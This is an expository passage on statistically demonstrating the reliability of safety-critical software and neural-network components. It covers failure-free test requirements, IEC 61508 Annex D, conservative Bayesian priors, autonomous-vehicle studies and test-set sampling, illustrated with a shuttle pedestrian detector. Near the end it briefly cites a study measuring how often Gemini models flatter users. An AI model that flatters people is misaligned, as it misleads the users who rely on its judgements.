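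Less serious events are more common, so testing claims about them takes less driving. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the failure-free distance is 3.9 million miles, which the hundred cars could cover in two months. But a fleet with a 20% lower injury rate still needs 161 million miles to demonstrate the improvement reliably. Kalra and Paddock also treated the human rate as known and fixed, although people underreport injuries and the American death rate had fallen from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles since 1994. They concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone. Fleets have grown a great deal since 2016, but the same formulas apply.

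### The case that nobody can measure 10^-9

Littlewood and Strigini approached the same problem with Bayesian statistics. They asked how long a program that has already run for t0 hours without failure is likely to go on running. A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible failure rates, and the test turns it into a posterior. To represent somebody with no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini gave every failure rate equal weight. After t0 failure-free hours, the posterior density of the rate λ is then t0 e^(−λt0). For any particular λ, the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the posterior gives

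R(t) = ∫ t0 e^(−λt0) e^(−λt) dλ = t0 / (t0 + t)

When t = t0, the result is one half. A program that has run for a year without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another year without failure, and a one-in-ten chance of running for nine more years. To conclude that a program has an even chance of surviving another 10^9 hours, the assessor must already have seen it run for 10^9 hours without failure.

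The same posterior gives a 95% probability that λ is below 3/t0, so with this prior the Bayesian and classical answers are the same. Littlewood and Strigini conceded that the prior was rather unrealistic, but a different way of representing ignorance would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. An assessor with stronger prior beliefs can claim more. In their example, though, someone who sees 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours must have given it nearly even odds before the test.

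In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli went further and argued that nobody could measure such rates statistically. They considered a required failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10^10 hours. The first failure of such a system would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

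One failure is also too few to distinguish a good system from a bad one. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a mean time to failure of 10^10 hours from one ten times shorter, and accepts a 5% risk of rejecting the good system. A test that stops at the first failure accepts the bad system more than half the time. To reduce the risk of accepting the bad system to about 1%, the tester must wait for three failures, which takes an average of 342 years even with 10,000 copies running at once.

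Butler and Finelli then looked for ways to shorten the testing. They fitted a growth model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, removing bugs had cut the failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. For the other programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Running several versions of the program and taking a vote doesn't avoid the problem either, because the versions may fail together and the tester would have to measure how often they do.

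Butler and Finelli found one exception that matters for learned components, which is systems that receive inputs infrequently. The test time depends on how many inputs the system receives in service and how quickly a tester can run each one. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs the full 1.14 million years of testing. One that receives an input every hour needs 32 years, and one that receives an input every day needs 16 months. Butler and Finelli set these systems aside because their subject was real-time control, where ten inputs a second is normal. They also warned that checking whether an answer is right often takes much longer than producing it. For fast systems, they saw only two options, relaxing the requirement or giving up on measuring it, and wrote that "neither option is very appealing".

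### Why there is no fixed limit

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper showed how much failure-free operation a given claim needs at a given confidence level, and left readers to judge whether that much was feasible. Many later writers cited it for a numerical limit, usually that nobody can justify a probability of failure on demand below 10^-4 or 10^-5. Littlewood and Strigini replied in 2011 that they had set no such limit, and that "claiming that the same limits apply to all systems would be absurd". What is feasible depends on the system, on the evidence that engineers can collect about it, and on what people know about systems of that type. For example, a nuclear protection system may consist of a few lines of code with no operating system, while air traffic control runs on huge networks of interacting programs.

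The number of demands alone does not make it impractical to test the shuttle's detector in simulation. If each simulated encounter takes one second to run, the 29,956 demands for a pfd of 10^-4 take a little over eight hours, and the three million for 10^-6 take about five weeks.

Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence in the results then depends on the test harness, which feeds situations to the component, and the oracle, which decides whether each output is correct. If the oracle notices only half of the detector's failures, a run with no observed failures supports a failure-rate limit twice as high as the formula gives. If the oracle overlooks the same people as the detector, a longer run will not reveal those failures. An assessor who thinks there is a 3% chance that the harness is faulty cannot get beyond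 97% confidence from simulation alone, however many demands the engineers run.

### The rules in IEC 61508-7

Annex D of IEC 61508 part 7 (IEC, 2000) turns this arithmetic into guidance by listing the failure-free history that software needs for each SIL. At 95% confidence, SIL 3 needs 30,000 demands or 3 × 10^8 hours, and SIL 4 needs ten times as many. The second edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), keeps the annex as information rather than a requirement and describes it as an approach for existing software.

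These figures apply to the strict end of each band. SIL 3 covers pfds from 10^-4 to 10^-3, and 30,000 demands support 10^-4. Ladkin and Littlewood's tables start from the lenient end, so they require a tenth as much evidence. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system at SIL 3 and has logs of about 10^8 failure-free hours. That is more than the 3 × 10^7 hours their table requires, but less than the 3 × 10^8 hours required by Annex D. A safety case should therefore state the failure rate it claims as well as the SIL.

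Annex D sets five conditions for testing software that acts on demand. The test demands must have the same distribution as real ones, the runs must be independent, some mechanism must detect any failure, there must be more than 100 runs, and none may fail. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) explains how a nuclear protection system can meet them. At Sizewell B, engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the final version of the primary protection system to support a probability of failure on demand of 10^-3 at 99% confidence, which requires at least 4,603. Such a system normally resets after each shutdown, so one run does not affect the next. Failures are also easy to detect, because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown. The right output for a pedestrian detector varies, so its team must establish for each encounter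 who was there and whether the bus needed to brake.

The annex also describes a test that spreads inputs evenly over their whole range. Checking two sensor readings to within 1% of their range takes 10,000 tests (100 × 100). Three readings take a million, and a camera image contains thousands of values. An even spread ignores how often each input occurs, so the result is not a pfd. Jones (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, wondered whether the purpose was to keep costs down. He was replying to a colleague who reported that almost everyone agreed Annex D was not enough, but that people disagreed a lot about what to add. Jones thought a fuller document would be premature because so few people had done experiments on software reliability.

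Ladkin and Littlewood's main complaint is that developers collect operating hours, plug them into the table and read off a level. This method fails for the client with the operating system. An operating system keeps state from startup to shutdown, so everything it receives in between, including the timing, counts as a single input. Hardly any of these sequences occur twice. The client would have to show that future use will have the same distribution of sequences as the logs, and Ladkin and Littlewood could not see how anyone would do that.

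They insist that the distributions be identical, whereas Annex D lets engineers pool experience from several sites if the operational profiles are merely "similar". Their example is software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The logs don't contain that combination because nobody uses the mode in normal service. If the new application occasionally produces it, the software will fail each time, even though the two distributions match everywhere else. Similarly, if one demand in 1,000 is of a kind that the tests never included, the component may fail on all such demands, and its pfd is then at least 10^-3 even if the tests appeared to support 10^-4.

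Some relevant conditions may not look like inputs at all. In another of their cases, a developer assured assessors that the team had deliberately avoided making a program depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Hours logged with a good signal would not have revealed the dependence.

Failures can also go unrecorded. The calculation depends on the number of actual failures, so a log with no failures in it is useful only if somebody would have noticed every one, including any that another fault masked. On the shuttle, a safety driver who brakes early for a pedestrian may hide the fact that the detector missed the person. The engineers must replay the recording and count the demand as a failure if the detector did not report the person in time.

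## Using prior evidence without overstating it

Identical test results can justify different conclusions about two detectors. Suppose nine in ten of one company's detectors have a pfd of 10^-5, and the tenth is just over the shuttle's limit of 10^-4. At a second company, the proportions are reversed. One detector from each company passes the failure-free test of 29,956 demands. A detector with a pfd of 10^-5 passes that test 74% of the time, and one just over the limit passes 5% of the time. The probability that the first company's detector has the lower pfd is therefore 0.9 × 0.74 / (0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.05), or 99%. For the second company's detector, it is 62%.

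The town therefore needs a prior belief as well as the test result to judge its own detector. Developers rarely have counts like nine in ten, but they know how the component performed in simulation and how similar components performed. A Bayesian calculation can use this knowledge, which may shorten the test. However, a full calculation requires a probability for every possible pfd, and nobody holds beliefs that detailed. Analysts usually fill in the rest with a curve that makes the mathematics easy.

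### How a convenient curve adds evidence

The usual prior is a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. After n failure-free demands, a prior with parameters a and b becomes a posterior with parameters a and b + n. When a = 1, the probability that the pfd exceeds p is (1 − p)^b before the test and (1 − p)^(b+n) after it. A prior with b = 20,000 therefore has the same effect as adding 20,000 failure-free demands to the test without anyone running them. Engineers who adopt it need only 9,956 real failure-free demands to reach 95% confidence, instead of 29,956. The prior has this effect even though its average pfd, 5 × 10^-5, is only half the shuttle's limit.

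This curve gives an 86% probability, before any testing, that the detector meets its limit. If the engineers can defend the 86% but not the shape of the curve, their belief is consistent with a detector that is either exactly at the limit or very slightly above it. Testing cannot distinguish these two cases, so their confidence stays at 86% no matter how many demands the detector handles. The rise to 95% depended on the shape, for which they had no evidence.

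Priors with the same average can still support different levels of confidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists three beta distributions with an average pfd of 10^-4. The probability that the pfd is no worse than 10^-4 is 60% under one, 63% under another and 83% under the third. Such differences would hardly matter if the data contained plenty of failures, but a safety-critical component should have few or none. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) points out that the conclusion is then very sensitive to the analyst's assumptions.

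### The worst prior that fits a belief

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is at most 10^-5. Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs. The assessor uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion after the test, and claims no more than that conclusion.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the idea in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), after watching how people argued about Sizewell B. The experts could not agree that the evidence supported a pfd of 10^-4 for its computer-based protection system. At one stage, some seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of 10^-4, 10^-3 was cautious enough to treat as true.

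To check this reasoning, suppose the assessor has confidence 1 − x that the pfd is at most y. The probability that the next demand fails is the average of the pfd over the assessor's prior, so the worst prior is the one with the highest average. It puts the probability 1 − x as high as the belief allows, at y, and the remaining x at a pfd of 1, a system that always fails. The average is

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

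Suppose an assessor has doubt x that a component's failure probability is no higher than y. To treat 10^-3 as the true failure probability when y is 10^-4, the assessor's doubt must be about 0.0009, which means 99.91% confidence in 10^-4. Because the doubt adds directly to the result, an assessor with 1% doubt cannot claim a failure probability below 1%, however small y is.

Even a short failure-free test greatly improves the claim, because a system that always fails can't pass it. An assessor who is 99% confident that the pfd is no higher than 0.0005 can claim only 0.0105 before testing. After 50 failure-free demands, the worst-case prior puts the remaining 1% of probability at a pfd of about 0.02 instead of 1, and the claim improves to 0.00057. But the claim can never fall below 0.0005, because the assessor has stated no belief about smaller values. Bishop and colleagues considered asking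 for a second belief about a much smaller pfd, but experts are known to judge such extremes badly. They thought experts would be more comfortable judging whether a system has no faults at all.

### Believing that a component never fails

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, worked out how much such a belief supports a prediction of reliability. Suppose the assessor gives a probability of 0.9 that the component never fails and says nothing about the other 0.1. After the component handles n demands without a failure, the assessor wants to know how likely it is to handle n more.

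The worst prior puts the whole 0.1 at a single pfd. Let q be the chance that a component with this pfd gets through n demands, so that its chance of getting through 2n is q². The chance of surviving the second n, given survival of the first, is

(0.9 + 0.1q²) / (0.9 + 0.1q)

The worst value of q lies between 0 and 1, because a faulty component with q close to 1 hardly ever fails, and one with q close to 0 would almost certainly have failed the test. Setting the derivative to zero gives q² + 18q − 9 = 0, so q = √90 − 9, or about 0.487. The expression then equals 2q, or 0.974. The component therefore has at least a 97.4% chance of surviving n more demands, compared with 50% for the assessor who started from ignorance.

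For a general prior probability θ of never failing, the same steps give 2√θ / (1 + √θ). A θ of 0.5 gives 83%, a θ of one ninth gives exactly 50%, and lower values give less, so the ignorance prior is less cautious than it looks.

Whether anybody can defend a θ of 0.9 depends on the component. Bishop and colleagues imagine an expert who says that a system's makers may have got it completely right, because it does something very simple, has a simple design and has passed some formal verification. This is reasonable for a small protection system, and perhaps for a simple monitor that watches a neural network, but it isn't credible for the network itself. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) divides a network's error rate into three parts. One comes from imperfect training and another from the limits of the chosen type of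 network. The third remains for any classifier, because people sometimes give the same image different labels. The shuttle's engineers have probably also seen earlier versions of the detector miss people.

The engineers might instead claim a 0.9 probability that the pfd is at most some small positive number ε. The worst prior then puts that 0.9 probability exactly at ε, and the chance of surviving n more demands drops to 0.974 × (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million, the chance is 96.4% for n = 10,000 and 88.1% for n = 100,000, so the change makes little difference over short periods. For a million demands it is only 36%, whereas a belief in perfection would still give 97.4%, because a perfect component never fails.

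### The studies of autonomous vehicles

Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied the method to the question that Kalra and Paddock had asked about self-driving cars. The claim is that the probability of a fatal event per mile is no more than p. Before road testing, the assessor has confidence θ that the car meets a stricter engineering goal ε. After n miles without a death, the worst prior puts θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above p. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds θ/(1 − θ) by ((1 − ε)/(1 − p))^n, and for 95% confidence the result must reach 19 to 1. Solving for n gives approximately

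n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human fatality rate, 1.09 × 10^-8 per mile, and the goal ε a hundred times lower. With 90% prior confidence that the car meets the goal, it needs to drive 69 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock, who used no prior, calculated 275 million. With only 10% prior confidence, the car needs 476 million, so a weak prior can require more testing than no prior. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses the method and suggests that fairly high prior confidence could make the testing feasible.

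The same formula applies to the shuttle's detector, with a limit of 10^-4 and a goal of 10^-5.

| Prior confidence that the pfd is at most 10^-5 | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence in 10^-4 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 10% | 57,100 |

The engineers' prior confidence in the goal must exceed about 56% to reduce testing below the 29,956 demands required by the classical method, although a 95% posterior probability and a 95% classical confidence level mean different things. The goal must also be well below the limit. If the engineers are 90% confident only that the probability of failure per demand is at most 5 × 10^-5, they need about 14,900 demands.

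Deaths during the test greatly increase the miles required. For a claim of 8.72 × 10^-9 after 43 deaths, a uniform prior, which gives every rate equal weight, requires 6.4 billion miles, and the conservative method requires 79 billion. The difference comes from a third belief, that no car can have a death rate below 10^-15 because a tyre or an engine may always fail. Once people have died, the worst prior places its 90% at this floor instead of at the goal. Deaths are almost impossible at that rate, so each one is strong evidence for the bad 10%. A car with a strong prior can therefore lose most of the benefit after one death.

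In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how many more miles are needed if the company moves the car to a second city after those 69 million miles. The same calculation applies to a new version of the software. An assessor who is certain that the new city is no more dangerous needs no further miles. One who is 99% sure needs 19 million, and one who is 80% sure needs 170 million, more than twice the original test. Driving much further in the first city can even make the claim harder to support, because the record there eventually becomes so good that, if the claim is false, the most plausible explanation is that the second city is more dangerous.

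### Conservative for one purpose only

A prior that is the worst case for one question may be too optimistic for another. In the shuttle example, suppose the engineers have 90% confidence in a pfd of 10^-5 and see 12,000 demands without a failure. The prior that makes a failure on the next demand most likely puts the remaining 10% at a pfd of about 9.7 × 10^-5, just inside the limit. Anyone who reused this prior to judge whether the detector meets the limit would conclude that it certainly does. The worst prior for that question puts the 10% just outside the limit, which gives 96% confidence that the detector meets it. Zhao and colleagues show errors in the same direction for the vehicles.

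Poor records can cause a similar mistake. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor whose log shows that it failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They find that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

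An earlier paper, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), gives a general solution to the common problem of estimating the chance that a component survives the next m demands. The assessor divides the possible pfds into intervals and assigns a probability to each. Salako and Muhammad prove that the worst prior can be found using only one point in each interval, so the assessor can search over one number per interval instead of infinitely many prior distributions.

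They used this to measure how much the required amount of testing depends on the assumptions in a uniform prior. An assessor with that prior needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99% confident that the next 46 will also be failure-free. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three intervals of the failure probability per demand, with boundaries at 10^-6 and 10^-4, and assumed the worst-case distribution within each interval. The requirement rose to 46,861 demands. If one failure occurs during testing, the two requirements rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

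If an assessor has stated only a probability that the component is perfect, a single failure reduces the guaranteed chance of surviving further demands to zero, no matter how many successes surround it. The failure rules out perfection, and the remaining probability may belong to a component that nearly always fails. Salako and Muhammad defend this result because the assessor has offered nothing that excludes the bad case. To avoid this result, an assessor needs a belief that the component is very good but imperfect, which is the sensible belief about a neural network anyway.

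### When the tests may depend on each other

All these calculations assume independent demands. Salako and Zhao examined what happens if the assessor is not quite sure of that. Their model has two parameters, the pfd x and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. If λ equals x, the tests are independent, and if λ is larger, failures cluster. At the extreme, λ is 1 and the component either passes every test or fails every test. Its chance of passing them all is 1 − x. For a pfd of 10^-4, that is 0.9999 whether the engineers run ten tests or ten million, so lengthening the test provides no evidence against this extreme case.

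The shuttle's detector illustrates the effect. The engineers again have 90% confidence in a pfd of 10^-5, but now allow a 1% chance that the tests are positively dependent. In the worst case, that 1% falls on a detector whose tests either all pass or all fail and whose pfd is just over the limit.

| Failure-free demands | Confidence in 10^-4 if the tests are certainly independent | Confidence with 1% doubt |
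|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 45,000 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 38% |

Confidence peaks at about 45,000 demands and then falls towards zero. A detector with a pfd of 10^-5 should fail about five times in 500,000 demands, so a perfect record begins to look suspicious. The tests may have been too easy, or the oracle may have missed failures. The all-or-nothing detector is a fair description of a broken test harness.

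With a weaker prior, even early testing adds almost no confidence. If the doubts about independence and about the goal are both 10%, confidence in the goal never rises noticeably above 90% and falls to 77% after 100,000 failure-free demands. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, advise assessors to look for stronger evidence before they start testing in such cases. In one of their examples, 100,000 failure-free tests support a pfd of 4.7 × 10^-5 at 99% confidence if the tests are independent. A 0.35% doubt about independence raises that pfd to 0.1.

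Believing that the component might be perfect would prevent the decline, since perfection is a good explanation for a failure-free record. With a 90% belief that the shuttle never fails and the same 1% doubt, confidence in it would level off at 98.9%. Developers of neural networks also lose this protection when they give up the claim of perfection.

A few failures can support a stronger claim than none. One failure among many successes shows that the component is not all-or-nothing and that the oracle can recognise a failure. In Salako and Zhao's vehicle example, confidence eventually approaches certainty after a few failures but collapses after none. Failures still make the test much longer, especially when they are clustered, and if the assessor's initial suspicion of dependence is too strong, they permanently reduce confidence to zero. It therefore makes more sense to test the doubts directly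 than to hope for failures, for instance by giving the oracle recordings in which the detector is known to miss someone.

### What could justify a prior for a learned component

The best evidence would be a track record. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, after similar verification, later proved good enough in long use. Suppose a company has built 20 comparable detectors by the same process and all of them met the goal of 10^-5. The true success rate of the process could still be as low as 86%, since a process with that rate would produce 20 successes in a row about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Something like 86% is therefore a defensible prior. However, showing that one detector meets 10^-5 takes about 300,000 failure-free demands, or 34 years of driving for one shuttle. A company with a large fleet could collect this evidence, but a newcomer couldn't.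 A detector with a new network design or new training data also may not be similar enough to the other 20 for their record to apply.

A part of the system that doesn't learn may provide a stronger basis for confidence. If a simple, conventionally verified mechanism can bring the vehicle to a safe stop whenever the network goes wrong, engineers can justify high confidence in the vehicle as a whole, though this doesn't support a claim about the network alone. Zhao and colleagues rely mainly on this approach in both vehicle studies.

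Simulation results and checks on the network during development can also support the prior, if the engineers don't count them twice. Demands used to raise the prior from 50% to 90% can't be counted again among the 8,300 in the final test.

Trends in reliability are a weaker source for a prior. In their 2019 study, Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's records of human drivers taking over from the software, and estimated a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next takeover. They would accept a well-checked trend as a source for a prior but not as a safety claim, because the latest update may have broken the trend and nobody would know until the next failure. Takeovers also depend on how alert the drivers are and how much they trust the software.

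One objection is that all such priors are opinion. If one assessor says 90% and another says 10%, the required distance changes from 69 million to 476 million miles. A developer who can't afford the longer test has a strong incentive to accept the 90% figure. Zhao and colleagues concede that nobody has yet settled how to justify priors strong enough for the safety levels wanted for autonomous vehicles.

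Supporters of this method reply that assessors use opinion anyway, and that the method confines it to a few numbers that others can challenge. According to Bishop and colleagues, it was never clear how confident the Sizewell B assessors were in the 10^-3 they accepted, or how confident they needed to be. Even a calculation that fails to support the claim is useful, because it shows which evidence is missing. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) also proposed checking opinions against facts, by testing experimentally whether confidence gained from following a standard predicts failure-free operation.

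This addresses the complaint about hidden assumptions, but not the one about the 90% itself. The method guarantees the worst case only among priors that fit the stated belief, so the guarantee is wrong if that belief is wrong. Assessors can reduce this danger by calculating how much prior confidence the target requires. After 15,000 failure-free demands, the shuttle's engineers reach 95% confidence in 10^-4 only if their prior confidence in 10^-5 was at least 83%. Assessors can then ask whether the track record, the simulations and the design justify 83%, instead of having to invent a number.

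## Collecting test data that can support the claim

The shuttle's detector needs 29,956 failure-free demands, but only demands that meet four conditions count. They must follow the operational profile and be independent, the developers must not have used them before, and somebody must judge each result correctly. A longer test does not make up for breaking any of these conditions, so a safety case should state each one as a claim with its own evidence.

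| Claim about the test data | Evidence | How it usually fails | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The demands follow the operational profile | A written sampling procedure, records of the route | The team tests when and where driving is convenient | New conditions still turn up late in the test |
| The demands are independent | A count of separate encounters, trips and days | The team counts video images | Failures come in runs |
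| The developers have not used the demands | A log of who opened the data and of every test run | The team tunes the detector until it passes | The detector does worse on fresh recordings |
| The verdicts are correct | Checks of the labels against another source | Labellers overlook the same people as the detector | Labellers disagree with each other |

### Defining a domain that somebody can sample

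An ODD lists permitted conditions, which is not enough to draw a random sample of test cases. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes an audit catalogue from the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA that therefore requires a "stochastic application domain definition". In it, the developer describes the intended use and operating conditions, the technical requirements for the inputs (such as camera settings), and a sampling procedure that an outsider could follow to draw independent test cases. The developer must also set minimum performance requirements based on risk and show, with a statistical test on such a sample, that the system meets them.

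The meaning of a test result depends on how the test data were sampled. Schweighofer and colleagues imagine a system that looks for scratches on metal parts. Of these parts, 80% are blue and 20% are red. In a simple random sample, an accuracy of 80% could mean that the system judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. In a sample with equal numbers of each colour, the same accuracy would mean it judges at least 60% of the red parts correctly.

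TÜV AUSTRIA published the first version of the catalogue in 2021, and *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) sets out the principle behind it. The certificate does not come from an accredited scheme and does not replace the conformity assessment that the EU's AI Act requires. Applying the catalogue also takes judgement. Auditors decide whether a sample fits the written definition by asking how an "average informed user" would read that definition, and two reasonable people might disagree about whether the day of the town's street festival belongs in the shuttle's domain.

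The team then needs to know how often each condition occurs. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends using real-world data or, if that is unavailable, a representative simulation, a physically motivated assumption or expert judgement, in that order of preference. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) argues that nobody can characterise the distribution perfectly for something as complex as automated driving, so every measured failure rate is an approximation.

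Stefani and colleagues tried ways to compare test data with a target distribution, using 1.97 million rows from simulated aircraft encounters. Relative altitude values spanned 93% of the permitted range and filled 90% of its bins. However, most were within 500 feet of zero, while the target, which was assumed for the demonstration, spread over 2,800 feet in each direction. Data can therefore cover a range well and still have the wrong proportions. With so many rows, the usual chi-squared test rejected even a variable that matched its target almost exactly. The researchers instead used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the sum of P ln(P/Q) over all bins, where P is a bin's share of the target and Q is its share of the data. The divergence is zero for a perfect match, and they suggest calling anything below 0.05 excellent.

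That threshold is too lenient for rare failures. Suppose a condition makes up one demand in 1,000, but a test of 30,000 demands includes it once instead of 30 times. The divergence is only about 0.002 and no bin is empty, so the data count as excellent. If the detector fails half the time in that condition, its pfd is at least 5 × 10^-4, five times the shuttle's limit, and the one relevant test demand has an even chance of not revealing the problem. Checking one variable at a time can also miss gaps, because a test set may have the right shares of rain and darkness but no rain in the dark.

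### When 1% of use holds most of the failures

Suppose low sun shines into the shuttle's camera in 1% of demands, and the detector misses 8 people in 1,000 in those demands and 2 in 100,000 in the rest. Its pfd is then 0.01 × 0.008 + 0.99 × 0.00002, or about 10^-4, and 80% of its failures happen in low sun.

| How the team collected the test set | Share with low sun | Average pfd in the test |
|---|---|---|
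| Random sample of service | 1% | 1.0 × 10^-4 |
| Mostly midday driving | 0.1% | 2.8 × 10^-5 |
| Deliberate search for hard cases | 50% | 4.0 × 10^-3 |

The midday team would report a detector more than three times better than the limit, and the team that searched for hard cases would report one 40 times worse. Both could have got the right answer by measuring the pfd separately in each condition, or stratum, and averaging the results, weighted by each stratum's share of real use. Wiesbrock (2026) illustrates this in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94%, another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%, and the actual mix in Germany gives 90.7%.

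Deliberate stratification can also make a test more precise. A random sample of 40,000 demands would contain about four failures, and its estimate of the pfd would have a standard error of 5.0 × 10^-5. If the team takes a sixth of the 40,000 from low sun and reweights, the standard error falls to 2.7 × 10^-5, which would take about 140,000 random demands. However, the team still needs a lot of ordinary demands. Even if the other 33,300 contain no failure, their upper bound at 97.5% confidence is 1.1 × 10^-4, which exceeds the limit before anyone adds the failures in low sun. (Each stratum needs 97.5% so that the two bounds together hold with 95% confidence.)

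The weights need evidence too. If low sun actually affects 2% of demands, the pfd is 1.8 × 10^-4. Engineers also have to decide how finely to divide the domain. Wiesbrock recommends dividing it until the failure rate is likely to be uniform within each class. He concedes that hardly anyone can do this systematically, but reports that even a rough statistical model gave much better results than choosing combinations of conditions without regard to their frequency.

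A fleet may have millions of recordings when people can label only a few thousand. The team can label a larger share of the difficult recordings and weight the results to compensate. *DeepSample* (2024) applies this kind of sampling to neural networks. If the team labels one in 10 of the difficult recordings and one in 1,000 of the easy ones, each failure on a difficult recording counts as 10 failures and each failure on an easy one counts as 1,000. One failure on a supposedly easy recording therefore changes the estimate as much as 100 failures on difficult ones.

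*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) found that stratifying test data by the network's own confidence, as a measure of difficulty, works much worse when the network fits the operational data poorly, which is when a team most needs the test. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, compared selection methods on 17 models that analyse program code. Measures of a model's uncertainty were good at finding failures early, while measures based on its internal representations gave more reliable estimates of accuracy. A test set assembled to find faults may therefore be poor for estimating a failure rate.

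### Conditions missing from the test set

Reweighting cannot help with a condition that never appeared in the test. A formula by I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the share of real demands that involve such conditions. It divides the number of conditions seen exactly once by the number of demands in the test. If 60 conditions appeared once in 30,000 demands, about 0.2% of future demands will involve a condition that the test missed. The detector could fail on all of them, so the test cannot rule out a pfd of 2 × 10^-3.

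The answer depends on what counts as a condition. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) examines this problem using data from motion sensors that people wear while they walk, sit or climb stairs. One dataset had 14 activities, which became 78 conditions when further divided by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. With a still finer division, an estimated 95% or so of use fell into conditions with fewer than five examples. If engineers divide finely enough, every demand is unique and the estimate is 100%. They should therefore make only distinctions that could affect the detector. They should also count encounters instead of images, because otherwise an unusual costume that the detector encountered once, but that appears in 30 consecutive images, would count as seen 30 times.

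The team can use the estimate to detect a large gap, but not to show that the gaps are small enough for the shuttle. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61/n for n demands. With 30,000 demands, this means a typical error of 0.0045, which is 45 times the shuttle's limit of 10^-4. Reducing the worst-case error to that limit would take 61 million demands. Many real distributions give smaller errors than the worst case, but the team would have to show that its own distribution does.

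### Why video images are not separate trials

Statisticians account for the strong correlation between images from one encounter with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of images, m is the number per encounter, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two images from the same encounter, from 0 if the results are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.9, the denominator is 27.1, so 100,000 images count as about 3,700. If there are no failures, the 95% upper bound on the error rate per image rises from 3 × 10^-5 to about 8 × 10^-4. For tests with failures, Franco et al. (2014) describe how survey statisticians replace n with the effective size in the Clopper-Pearson formula and scale the number of failures to match.

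Weak correlation within groups also matters when the groups are large. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) examines how often Google's Gemini models flatter their users, based on 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was only 0.171, but the responses were only as informative as about 1,716 independent ones, and the study's confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow.

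The formula needs the correlation between failures, which can differ from the correlation between the network's scores. In *The Exceedance Design Effect*, Noonan (2026) gives an example with 11,873 reading-comprehension questions grouped by paragraph. A model's scores were practically uncorrelated within paragraphs (−0.003), but being in the top tenth of scores had a correlation of 0.064. If the groups differ in size, m has to be the sum of the squared sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. For example, if half the encounters have 10 images and half have 50, m is 43, while the average size is 30. Noonan warns that the effective size is an approximation based on variance and can't replace n exactly in a guarantee.

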